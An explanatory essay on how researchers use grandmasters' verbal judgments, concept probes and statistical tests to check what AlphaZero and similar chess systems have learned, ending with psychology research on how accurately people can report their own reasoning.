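# Using experts' verbal judgments to validate what an AI system has learned

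## What is being checked when an expert judges an AI's play?

Researchers who want to know what an AI system has learned often ask an expert to evaluate what it does. A chess grandmaster comments on a program's moves, or a doctor reviews a program's diagnoses, and the researchers treat the comments as evidence about the system. The quality of that evidence depends on the expert, how the researcher asked the question, and exactly what the expert's statement claims. Most of the relevant research concerns board games, because researchers can often check independently whether a move was good. The evidence is harder to assess when the system plays better than the expert, as chess programs have for more than two decades.

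Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe a typical case in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They gave chess positions to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and asked each to find the best move before seeing the choice of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3 after all. The purpose of the detour becomes clear only a few moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen, the strongest piece, for a knight and a bishop. White would lose after this exchange if the pawn had not moved, but stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable.

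The grandmasters in the study called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", found "something new" in them, and described some as "not natural". These remarks make different kinds of claims, which need different evidence. "Clever" is a verdict, a statement that a move or decision is good or bad. "Something new" is a claim about novelty, and "not natural" means that the move does not look human. Experts also make attributions, statements about what a system knows, values or intends. For example, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik credited a later version of the program with a better understanding of king safety.

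### Engines, ratings and right answers

An engine is a program that evaluates positions in a game and chooses moves. Stockfish, a leading chess engine when AlphaZero appeared, scored a position by adding up features that people had written down and weighted, such as the value of the pieces, their mobility and the safety of the king. AlphaZero has no such list and instead uses a neural network, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The network takes in the board and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead, examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

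The network started with random settings and learned by playing against itself. In each training game, the search picked the moves for both sides, and the rules determined the result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). Training then adjusted the network to bring its estimate closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search had favored. In chess, this took 44 million games and about nine hours. The procedure didn't include king safety or any other idea from chess books, so experts who use such terms to describe AlphaZero's play are supplying the terms themselves.

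Researchers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint can play, so an early one can play a match against a late one.

Match results feed into an Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which only differences matter. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

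A player rated 100 points above the opponent should therefore score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64, per game. AlphaZero's match against Stockfish fits this rating gap, since 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses gave it a score of 64 out of 100. A player with 64 wins and 36 losses would also come out 100 rating points ahead, so the rating doesn't show how many games were won, drawn or lost.

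Ground truth means the correct answer, which must be established independently of the expert's opinion. For chess positions with up to seven pieces, including kings, it comes from a tablebase, a database computed backwards from checkmate that gives the exact result of every position under perfect play. Positions with more pieces also have a true value. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the first version of their study, write of "an ultimately verifiable 'truth' in the position". But nobody can look that value up, because chess has not been solved.

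The usual substitute is a rollout: an engine plays the position out many times, and the average result serves as an estimate of its value. With 100 games the standard error of that average can reach five percentage points; with 10,000 it is at most half a point. More games will not remove the engine's own misjudgments, which go into every playout. (The word has a second use in this literature, for a single line of moves inside an engine's search.)

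### What would confirm each claim

A verdict is the easiest of these claims to check. A tablebase settles the matter if no more than seven pieces remain. With more pieces, as when the bishop moved to g5 on the ninth turn, a researcher can play out games from the positions after the expert's move and after the engine's, and compare the average results. Schut and colleagues marked their grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's own choices, which is reasonable in a study of whether people can learn from AlphaZero. Using those choices to check praise for AlphaZero would be circular, so an unrelated engine would have to play out the games. The researcher also has to define "good". A tablebase treats all moves that keep the win as equally good, but a grandmaster may call one of them bad because it makes the game harder for a human to win.

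Even if the check confirms that the bishop move is best, it doesn't show that AlphaZero understands weakened kings. AlphaZero prefers a line of play because its estimates for that line came out higher, and Schut and colleagues point out that many conceptual explanations can fit the same preference. The line may lead to something desirable, such as more active pieces, or avoid something undesirable, such as the loss of a piece. Or two lines may have had nearly equal estimates, so that the choice between them was arbitrary.

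An AI's preference between two good moves can be arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting points and examined a much-studied opening position where Black can choose between a knight move and a pawn move that many players today consider equally good. One trained network gave the knight move a probability of 92.8 per cent and the pawn move 2.0 per cent, while another gave the knight move 5.5 per cent and the pawn move 89.2 per cent. An expert who knew only one of these networks could correctly say that it played a good move, but would be wrong to add that AlphaZero had found the other move inferior.

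So an expert who credits an AI with a concept needs evidence beyond the move that suggested it. One approach is to test the AI in unfamiliar positions where the same concept applies. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays ordinary chess without search at an Elo rating of about 2750, which is grandmaster strength. Its play drops to somewhere near amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces, even though the strategic principles of chess still hold there. An expert who had seen only the ordinary games could have been right about every move and still been wrong to conclude that the network had grasped those principles.

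Lomasov and colleagues also used concept probes, simple models trained to detect a human concept from a network's internal activity. They trained probes for six concepts on ordinary positions, including the knight outpost (a square where a knight is hard to drive away), then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled. With the most accurate of their three methods, accuracy fell by between 4 and 11 percentage points, including a drop from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for knight outposts. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The collapse in play supports that conclusion better than the probe results do, because a probe trained on one kind of position may simply transfer badly to another, and 40 test positions per concept is a small sample.

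Even a probe that works well doesn't prove that the network uses the concept attributed to it. As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, probes of this kind show correlation, not causation. In their results, a probe could recover Stockfish's "imbalance" score from AlphaZero's early layers, but the score had almost no weight in predicting how the network evaluated positions, and the probe could no longer find it at the end of the network's main body. The network apparently contained the information without using it to evaluate positions. To show that a concept affects play, a researcher has to strengthen or suppress the activity that carries the concept and see whether the moves change as the attribution predicts. Without a test of this kind, an explanation may be what McGrath and colleagues call an "alternative rationalisation", which fits the moves but doesn't describe the computation that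 produced them.

Some of this talk is only shorthand. Players say that an engine "wants" the pawn on h6 because that is the quickest way to predict its next move, and the prediction can be right whatever happens inside the program. Even as shorthand, the remark can be tested, because it should hold in other positions of the same type.

Checking whether a move or idea is new means searching the record of human chess. This is fairly easy for a single move, since databases hold games going back some five centuries, but it is hard for an idea. Provoking a pawn weakness is an old idea, and players sacrificed queens long before there were computers, but the bishop manoeuvre combined the two in an unfamiliar way. Schut and colleagues argue that any description in words will make a new concept resemble old ones, because the words already describe old ones, so they measured novelty without words.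 They represented each candidate concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and tested how well they could rebuild that direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction at every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed an earlier filter.

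The measure is limited because it depends on which human games go into the comparison and uses AlphaZero's network to represent them. It is still a better test than an expert's surprise. Commentators were surprised when the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Such surprise is a reason to search the record of human games, but it can't replace that search.

A strong player has some authority on whether a move looks human, because their own play is an example of human play. The grandmaster who chose e3 showed that at least one very good player would not go to g5. But one player is a small sample, and people who know that a move came from an engine may find it mechanical for that reason. A blind test avoids this bias. The researcher mixes human and engine moves, hides their origin, and counts how often judges tell them apart.

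Game records let researchers compare an AI with human players without a judge. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves using entropy, which is higher when choices are more varied. AlphaZero began training with all twenty possible first moves about equally likely, at 4.32 bits, and narrowed to an average of 2.86. Human players' choices became more varied, rising from 0.33 bits in games before 1800, when nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. An expert who saw only the finished program playing well-known openings might call its play quite human, but couldn't tell how differently that play had developed.

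### Agreement and accuracy

Reliability is how consistently the same expert repeats a judgment and other experts agree with it. Validity is whether the judgment is right. Suppose a researcher shows five masters an endgame with six pieces and asks whether White can force a win. All five say yes, and they give the same answer a month later, but the tablebase shows a draw. Their judgments of this position are perfectly reliable but wrong. This can easily happen if they all learned the same rule from the same books and the position is an exception to it.

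When verdicts are yes-or-no and the right answer is known, the rate at which two judges agree limits their average accuracy. If they agree on a fraction *a* of the positions, exactly one of them is right on each of the others, so their average accuracy must lie between (1 − *a*)/2 and (1 + *a*)/2. Judges who agree half the time can therefore average at most 75 per cent, but even perfect agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent.

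Studies often don't report even whether experts agree. Schut and colleagues reasonably gave each grandmaster a different set of concepts to cover more of them in the limited time that world champions could spare, so nobody knows whether a second champion would have found the same ideas unnatural. Attributions are harder to check than verdicts because no tablebase lists what a network understands, and a researcher who has only agreement to report may be tempted to present it as accuracy.

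### Why researchers ask experts anyway

Counting wins would avoid most of these problems, and it does establish whether a system is strong. When McGrath and colleagues matched checkpoints from a single training run, the network at 64,000 training steps won 79 of 100 games against the network at 32,000 steps, drew 20 and lost one, a gap of about 360 points by the Elo formula. The network had clearly learned something in between, but the score would be the same whether it had improved in attack, in defence or in avoiding blunders. Reading the games might show which, but McGrath and colleagues describe AlphaZero's play as "so far beyond a typical player", which is why they needed the former world champion to assess it.

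Automatic methods need human chess knowledge too. A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has defined. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish and wrote 116 more themselves, and the Chess960 test relied on labels from players rated above 2200. When McGrath's team used an algorithm to find patterns in AlphaZero's activity without predefined concepts, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. To explain a pattern, someone has to look at the positions where it appears and suggest what they have in common.

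The same study shows how such a suggestion can be followed up. The researchers examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 of the cases where it was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suggested that the network looks a little way ahead even before any search begins. Another of their probes, for whether a player was facing checkmate on the next move, bears on this idea because seeing the threat takes one move of foresight. Its accuracy rose all the way through the network.

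## What did grandmasters find when asked what AlphaZero had learned?

Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, read AlphaZero's games to try to work out what it had learned. He co-authored the study by McGrath and colleagues, which used four checkpoints from one training run, saved after 16k, 32k, 64k and 128k training steps. Each checkpoint played the next, and Kramnik received 100 random games from each of the three pairings. He gave his assessment before seeing the study's measurements, so they couldn't influence what he looked for.

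In the games between 16k and 32k, Kramnik thought 16k evaluated the pieces only crudely. It entered exchanges that lost material (the combined value of a player's pieces) and went on to lose, while 32k judged material well enough to take advantage. Between 32k and 64k, he saw the main difference in king safety. The 32k checkpoint underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own, although 64k also seemed somewhat stronger in every other respect. Against 128k, 64k still gave up material to attack, but 128k correctly judged which attacks would succeed. It took the material, defended and won. Kramnik saw less difference between these two in endgames and quiet manoeuvring.

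McGrath and colleagues don't mention hiding which checkpoint was which, and Kramnik's comments refer to the checkpoints by their training steps. He therefore probably knew which side had trained longer, which can affect whether a commentator calls a sacrifice brave or reckless. Hiding the labels would have made little difference for 16k and 32k, because 32k won all 100 games. It would have mattered more for 64k and 128k, where the results were closer. (The results that McGrath and colleagues published for that pairing, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for 128k, add up to only 80 games.)

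The Chess.com article *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* points out that Kramnik had already worked with DeepMind on chess variants, so he was not an outside judge either. A bigger problem is that a chess teacher might have guessed much of his account without seeing AlphaZero's games, since beginners also learn the value of the pieces before they learn to judge attacks. Nobody asked a second strong player to predict the order in which AlphaZero would learn these things, so it is hard to say how much Kramnik learned from the games and how much he already expected.

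### Comparing Kramnik's findings with the measurements

McGrath and colleagues had two ways to follow a concept through training. Their concept probes started from a score that a program could compute for any position, such as Stockfish's score for king safety. The probe was a weighted sum of the network's activity at one layer, and training adjusted the weights until the sum came as close as possible to that score on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so that the probe couldn't work out the concept by itself. On 30,000 new positions, they then computed

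$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the probe}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}$$

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. They repeated this at every layer and for many checkpoints. For comparison, they also trained probes on the bare board, on an untrained network and on random scores.

Many concepts could be read from the network only after about 32,000 training steps. For Stockfish's overall score, r² was very low early on, began to climb after 16,000 steps, and exceeded 0.75 in the later layers by 64,000. A second training run gave similar results, but Kramnik saw games from only one run.

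The other method tested how closely the concepts tracked AlphaZero's own estimate of who was winning. For each checkpoint, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_1c_1 + \dots + w_6c_6 + b)$$

where the six values of *c* are Stockfish's scores for material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. A large weight *w* means that the network's estimate rises and falls with that score. Material gained most of its weight between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps, which fits Kramnik's description of 16k and 32k well. King safety became substantially more important from 32,000 steps onwards, when he began to notice it.

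The agreement on king safety is weaker evidence than it seems, because mobility and threats became more important at the same time. If Kramnik had named mobility as the main difference, the same data would have seemed to confirm that too. None of the six scores corresponds to his account of 128k, because none measures whether an attack will succeed.

Some of the timing also changed between the two versions of the study. In the 2021 version, the weight on space emerged late in training. In the journal version, which used three training runs, material and space were the first to have weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 steps. The weight on king safety became clearly different from zero after 8,000 steps but stayed small until 32,000.

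Kramnik's idea of king safety may differ from Stockfish's definition. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no grandmaster's judgment of a position is equivalent to Stockfish's formula. A probe can therefore miss a concept that a grandmaster correctly noticed, because the formula defines it differently.

### Does tactical skill come first?

Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skill before positional skill. Tactics are short sequences of forcing moves that win material or give checkmate, while positional play improves the pieces and pawns gradually. McGrath and colleagues suggested that search depth explains this order. Early in training, the network gives all moves similar probabilities, so the search spreads over many moves and can't go far ahead. Once the network learns to give bad moves low probabilities, the same amount of computing allows the deeper search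 that positional plans need.

To test the remark, Kramnik chose ten openings that lead to sharp, tactical games and ten that lead to quiet, positional ones, all supposed to be equal for both sides. For each pairing of checkpoints, the researchers ran 100 games from each opening, or 1,000 per set, at about a second a move, with each checkpoint playing both colours.

| Pairing and type of opening | Later checkpoint won | Drew | Lost | Elo gap | Standard error |
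|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k v 64k, tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 | 14 |
| 32k v 64k, positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 | 12 |
| 64k v 128k, tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 | 9 |
| 64k v 128k, positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 | 7 |

McGrath and colleagues published no standard errors, but rough ones follow from the other columns. If *w* and *d* are the fractions of games won and drawn, the average score is *s* = *w* + *d*/2, and over *n* independent games its standard error is

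$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{w + d/4 - s^2}{n}}$$

Multiplying the standard error of *s* by 174/(*s*(1 − *s*)) converts it to Elo points. For the tactical games between 32k and 64k, *s* is 0.891 and its standard error is 0.008, or about 14 Elo points.

The later checkpoint's Elo advantage was larger in the tactical openings in both comparisons, as Kramnik's remark would suggest. But for 32k and 64k, the difference between 365 and 343 is only 22 points, with a standard error of about 18, so chance could easily explain it. For 64k and 128k, the difference is 29 points, with a standard error of about 12, which would be fairly good evidence if all the games were independent.

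The 100 games from each opening are not independent, because they share a starting position and often develop in similar ways. Even a correlation of 0.01 between their results would nearly double the variance of the averages. The standard error of the 29-point difference would rise to about 16, and the difference would no longer be significant at the 5 per cent level. With only ten openings of each type, one or two unusual openings could produce the whole difference.

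Whether the later checkpoint gained more in tactical or in positional openings also depends on how one counts draws. Positional openings produce more draws, and each draw pulls the average score towards one half, which reduces the Elo gap. Excluding draws reverses the comparison. 128k beat 64k in 91 per cent of decisive positional games but only 81 per cent of decisive tactical ones, and 64k beat 32k in 98 and 95 per cent respectively.

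McGrath and colleagues call the result "circumstantial evidence" that tactical skill might develop earlier or faster, and say that other explanations are possible. An opening is only an indirect measure of a skill, since a tactical blunder can decide a quiet game. The test also provides little evidence about which skill developed first. If positional skill developed later, the gains in positional openings should eventually overtake the gains in tactical ones, but there was no sign of this by the time the experiment stopped, at 128,000 of a million training steps. A more direct test would give every checkpoint tactical and positional problems with known solutions. The main text of the journal version omits the experiment.

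### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Kramnik described AlphaZero in terms that chess players already use, so he was unlikely to identify knowledge that has no name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the first version of the study with the bishop manoeuvre, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead extracted patterns from the network and then tested whether four grandmasters could learn them. The four were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Because Kramnik took part in both studies, they are not independent samples of expert opinion.

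The researchers first looked for positions that required advanced knowledge. From 1,308 AlphaZero games, they kept 3,974 positions where the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with another line that it had examined and rated lower. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activity that satisfied

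$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

where *z*⁺ is the activity after *t* moves of the chosen line and *z*⁻ the activity after *t* moves of the inferior one. Such a direction might represent something that AlphaZero was trying to achieve. They reversed the inequality to find things that it was trying to avoid. When many directions met the conditions, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which sets most of the entries to zero.

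To find which of these directions were useful, the researchers tried to teach each one to an early checkpoint of AlphaZero. They chose a checkpoint that agreed with AlphaZero's preferred move in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They also trained a checkpoint on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that any improvement came from the concept and not just from extra training. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions, and the researchers then tested the rest for novelty.

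The grandmasters received the puzzles at home. In the first phase, they had two hours to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. They wrote down their thoughts, which is a looser method than a think-aloud protocol (a record of what people say while they work).

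| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the last score as 44 per cent, which corresponds to 7 of 16. The counts in the table come from the journal version.

All four grandmasters improved, but the sample was small. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, a rise of 22 percentage points with a standard error of about 9. Nearly half of the extra correct answers came from the grandmaster who had started with none. The other three rose from 33 to 49 per cent, a gain of only about one and a half standard errors.

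In the journal version, Schut and colleagues also give results for each concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 can't be right, because scores change by whole puzzles, and no set of whole numbers with this average and this pattern of rises and falls has a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than seven. The players may well have improved, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error would make it.

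It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned, because they had no comparison group, unlike the student network. Every puzzle came from a position where a slightly weaker AlphaZero would have chosen a different move. After studying a dozen of these, a strong player might learn only to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but argue that top players already look for unusual ideas routinely. A control group could have settled the question by studying AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts and then taking the same final test.

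Schut and colleagues marked the answers against AlphaZero's own moves, so a higher score shows that a grandmaster had become better at predicting AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as playing better chess. They didn't count a matching move if the player's notes contained incorrect reasoning, and they checked that AlphaZero's estimate of each position agreed with the results of further games against itself. But they deliberately kept puzzles where the best move was only slightly better than the alternatives, because removing them would have left mostly tactical positions. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved its rook to d1, while the grandmaster preferred a different rook move or a king move. The researchers concede that many other moves were viable there.

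### What the players praised and what they played

Most of the compliments came after the grandmasters had seen AlphaZero's analysis. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to f5, but the grandmaster chose h5 and later called AlphaZero's idea "very interesting". In another, a grandmaster sacrificed a bishop for an attack that led only to a draw, while AlphaZero kept its advantage with a quiet pawn move. The grandmaster then called the sacrifice "too emotional".

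Such comments show that AlphaZero's analysis persuaded the players, but they are weak evidence that its moves were good, because the players knew the moves were AlphaZero's and had just read the best arguments for them. A player's judgment is better evidence when they reach it on their own. In one puzzle, the strongest move put a knight on a square where Black could capture it. After a long think, one grandmaster independently found the same move as AlphaZero and called it "by far the best move".

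The players who praised AlphaZero's ideas didn't always choose their moves differently afterward. Schut and colleagues report that in the final phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. They suggest that the players may have learned the concept but trusted familiar strategies more. The players may also have rejected the move because they hadn't learned the concept.

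One grandmaster studied a concept about gaining space while a pawn behind, and found AlphaZero's analysis "convincing". In a later puzzle on the same concept, the player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because Black could use a rook to keep the extra pawn. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook was badly placed there and White continued to advance. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had not learned the concept, though they would probably have concluded the opposite from the comment alone.

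Some disagreements are about what makes a move good. In a drawn endgame, AlphaZero offered a pawn exchange that forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster agreed that the position was a draw but called the offer "practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could have played on without risk and hoped for a mistake. AlphaZero's training gives no reward for making a draw difficult for the opponent, so AlphaZero rates all drawing moves equally.

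The grandmaster added that an engine doesn't understand practical play. Unlike most claims about what an engine understands, this one can be compared with what researchers know about the system's training. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so it never had to exploit the weaknesses of human opponents. This training explains its choice of move without reference to what it understands.

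### What probes and amplification add

When a grandmaster says that AlphaZero has learned about king safety, a probe can show when and in which layers information about king safety appeared in the network. A player can't see either of these in the games. But the probe may be detecting something else that usually accompanies unsafe kings, such as both queens being on the board. Testing the probe on new positions won't reveal the mistake if the two also occur together there.

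In chess, researchers often can't use the obvious remedy, which is to change the concept while leaving everything else alone. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move without exposing its king to check. Changing the position so that the opponent can't capture the queen would put the king in check and alter many other concepts.

Researchers can change the network's activity instead. In a method called concept amplification, Schut and colleagues replaced the activity *z* at one layer with

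$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)z + \alpha\beta\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}v$$

where *v* is the direction for the concept, and α and β control the size of the change. They applied this to puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection that groups positions by theme, with 100 positions for each. If *v* represents the theme and the network uses it, amplifying *v* should help AlphaZero solve that theme's puzzles. It did help in some cases, and it helped most with the directions that had best distinguished good lines from bad ones in earlier tests.

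This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, but *v* might still represent something that often accompanies the theme, or something that improves play in general. To rule this out, one would want to see amplifying the direction for knight outposts help more with outpost puzzles than with others. The change also has to be small. When the researchers tuned β on two themes, the score at one layer peaked at 59.4 with β at 0.01 and fell to 40.3 with β at 2. McGrath and colleagues had warned that interventions can push a network into states that never occur in normal play, where its output may stop making sense.

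The amplification experiments used themes that people had already named, so they support the method for finding directions but don't show that AlphaZero uses the new concepts the grandmasters studied. Neither study used amplification to test Kramnik's account. If king safety was the main difference between 32k and 64k, suppressing it in 64k should make that checkpoint misjudge attacks much as 32k did, but have little effect on its endgames.

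A grandmaster who says only "king safety" names a familiar concept but doesn't specify which version of it to test, and the results differ between versions. For White's king safety in the middlegame, the direction that Schut and colleagues found put essentially all of their test pairs in the right order. For the difference between White's and Black's king safety, the figure was about 80 per cent.

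New concepts are harder still, because somebody first has to describe them. Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves and linked each new concept to familiar ones, such as space, that tended to occur in the same positions. These links are a weak guide to meaning, since 29 per cent of all possible links passed the statistical test. They also didn't test whether the grandmasters could recognise a concept, for example by giving them a mixture of new positions and asking which ones belonged with the examples they had studied.

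### Experts as judges of chess puzzles composed by AI

DeepMind has also asked experts to judge chess puzzles that AI systems composed. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), the researchers trained several generators on four million puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Further training rewarded positions with a single clearly best move that is hard to see at first. With that reward alone, the generator soon kept producing the same high-scoring puzzle, so the researchers added checks for novelty, realism and appearance.

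In *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025), the researchers looked through the 50 top-scoring puzzles for each theme, checked their selection process with players rated 2200 to 2300, and put together a booklet. They sent it to Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess composition, and to the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. Sadler had co-written *Game Changer*, a book about AlphaZero's strategies. All three recognised creativity in the booklet, but the study found that even very strong experts often disagree about how creative a puzzle is.

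This approach avoids one problem with the AlphaZero puzzles, because an engine can check that a puzzle has only one good solution. The experts then judge only surprise and beauty, which have no ground truth. But they saw only the best of a very large output, and the published selection contains only puzzles they singled out. Their praise shows that the system can produce good puzzles, but not how often. Only a blind comparison could show whether its puzzles are as good as human ones.

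*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces most of the expert's work with language models. The researchers trained a system to recommend puzzles to users of Chess.com and compared its choices for 200 users with the site's own. Language models rated the puzzles using criteria that experts had designed, after calibration on a small number of expert ratings. The new system's puzzles scored 70.3 out of 100 for fun, against 65.6 for the site's choices, and the two sets scored the same for informativeness. The researchers call these findings preliminary. The ratings are easy to produce in large numbers, but if experts disagree about what makes a good puzzle, a model calibrated on a few of them may just reproduce their tastes.

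## Can experts say accurately how they reached a judgment?

Schut and colleagues judged the grandmasters' progress on AlphaZero's puzzles by their notes as well as their moves. Judging by notes works only if strong players can describe how they choose a move.

Having to speak or write may change how a player thinks, which psychologists call reactivity. A player's description may also leave out thoughts they had or include ones they didn't. Psychologists use the word veridicality for how closely a report matches the thinking it describes.

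### What people can report

Most research on the subject starts from the account in *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). In this account, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time, and can lose them within seconds when attention moves elsewhere. Long-term memory holds far more, but people must bring an item back into short-term memory to report it, and they sometimes bring back the wrong one. People can therefore report what they are attending to now and much of what they attended to a moment ago, but not the steps of a mental process that puts only its result into short-term memory.

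Someone multiplying 17 by 45, for example, may first work out that 7 times 45 is 315, and can report that step. Someone adding 3 and 4 just gets 7 and has no intermediate step to report, even though the brain has done something to produce the answer.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation. At Level 1, people say aloud what they are already thinking in words or numbers, which shouldn't change their thinking. At Level 2, they put images or other wordless thoughts into words, which may slow them down but shouldn't change the sequence of their thoughts. At Level 3, they have to process their thoughts further before they speak. They may have to pick out certain thoughts, such as every hazard they notice while driving, or work out something they wouldn't otherwise have needed, such as the reason for a move. This extra work can change what they think next.

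To collect a think-aloud protocol, a researcher asks people to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, without explaining it to anyone. Many people find this hard because they are used to explaining themselves, so Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend practising on simple problems such as 24 times 36. The result should be a string of fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four". They add that the results of more than 30 further studies, discussed in the 1993 edition of their book on the method, fitted the same distinction between thinking aloud and explaining.

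An invented chess example illustrates this distinction. Suppose that White's knight on c3 can capture a pawn on d5, but the knight also shields White's undefended rook on a1 from Black's bishop on g7. A player thinking aloud might say, "Knight takes, then the rook hangs. Hm. Rook b1 first, then takes." A listener without the board would struggle to follow, because the player doesn't say which knight, what it takes or what attacks the rook. But the words probably follow the player's attention closely, from a move to the danger it creates, then to a remedy. Most of this is Level 2, since players see much of it on the board before they put it into words.

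If the researcher then asks why the player moved the rook, the player might answer, "It was exposed on the long diagonal, and rooks belong on open files anyway." The first reason matches what the player said before moving, but the second is a rule from chess books that the player may have thought of only when asked. Both sound equally sincere, and only the earlier protocol gives the researcher grounds for trusting the first more than the second. If the researcher had demanded reasons before the move, the player might have started looking for open files and chosen a different move.

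The wording of a question also affects how strong the answer is as evidence. A player who hears "Were you worried about your rook?" can say yes without remembering anything. The answer is better evidence if the player names the rook when asked "Were you worried about anything?", and better still if the player mentions it unprompted. Similarly, if a researcher asks a grandmaster whether AlphaZero's move was about king safety, the grandmaster can say yes without having thought of king safety before the question.

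### Reasons that people supply afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often have no access to the causes of their own judgments. In their best-known experiment, they posed as consumer researchers in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair.

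When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people might have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. They had discovered it by accident, while trying to influence choices with smells, and suggested that shoppers looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen everything.

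Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by considering what could plausibly have caused it, rather than by recalling how they made it. The knit or sheerness of a stocking is a plausible reason for preferring it, but its place on the table isn't. Such explanations can still be correct, because the plausible cause is sometimes the real one.

Choice blindness experiments, which the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall introduced in 2005, give more direct evidence. A participant looks at photographs of two faces and chooses the more attractive one. The experimenter secretly swaps the photographs, hands over the rejected one, and asks why the participant chose it. Most people don't notice the swap, and many give reasons for a choice they didn't make. Some mention a feature that only the rejected face has, which can't have been why they chose the other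 one. They aren't remembering their decision, though they may be accurately describing what they like about the picture in front of them.

If people explain their choices by thinking of plausible causes, an outsider should be able to explain those choices equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five facts, including whether the applicant had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and said how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the application, estimated how such facts would influence their own judgments.

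For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the measured effects of the five facts, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, the participants' reports correlated −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the measured effects, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that even a correct report shouldn't count as self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

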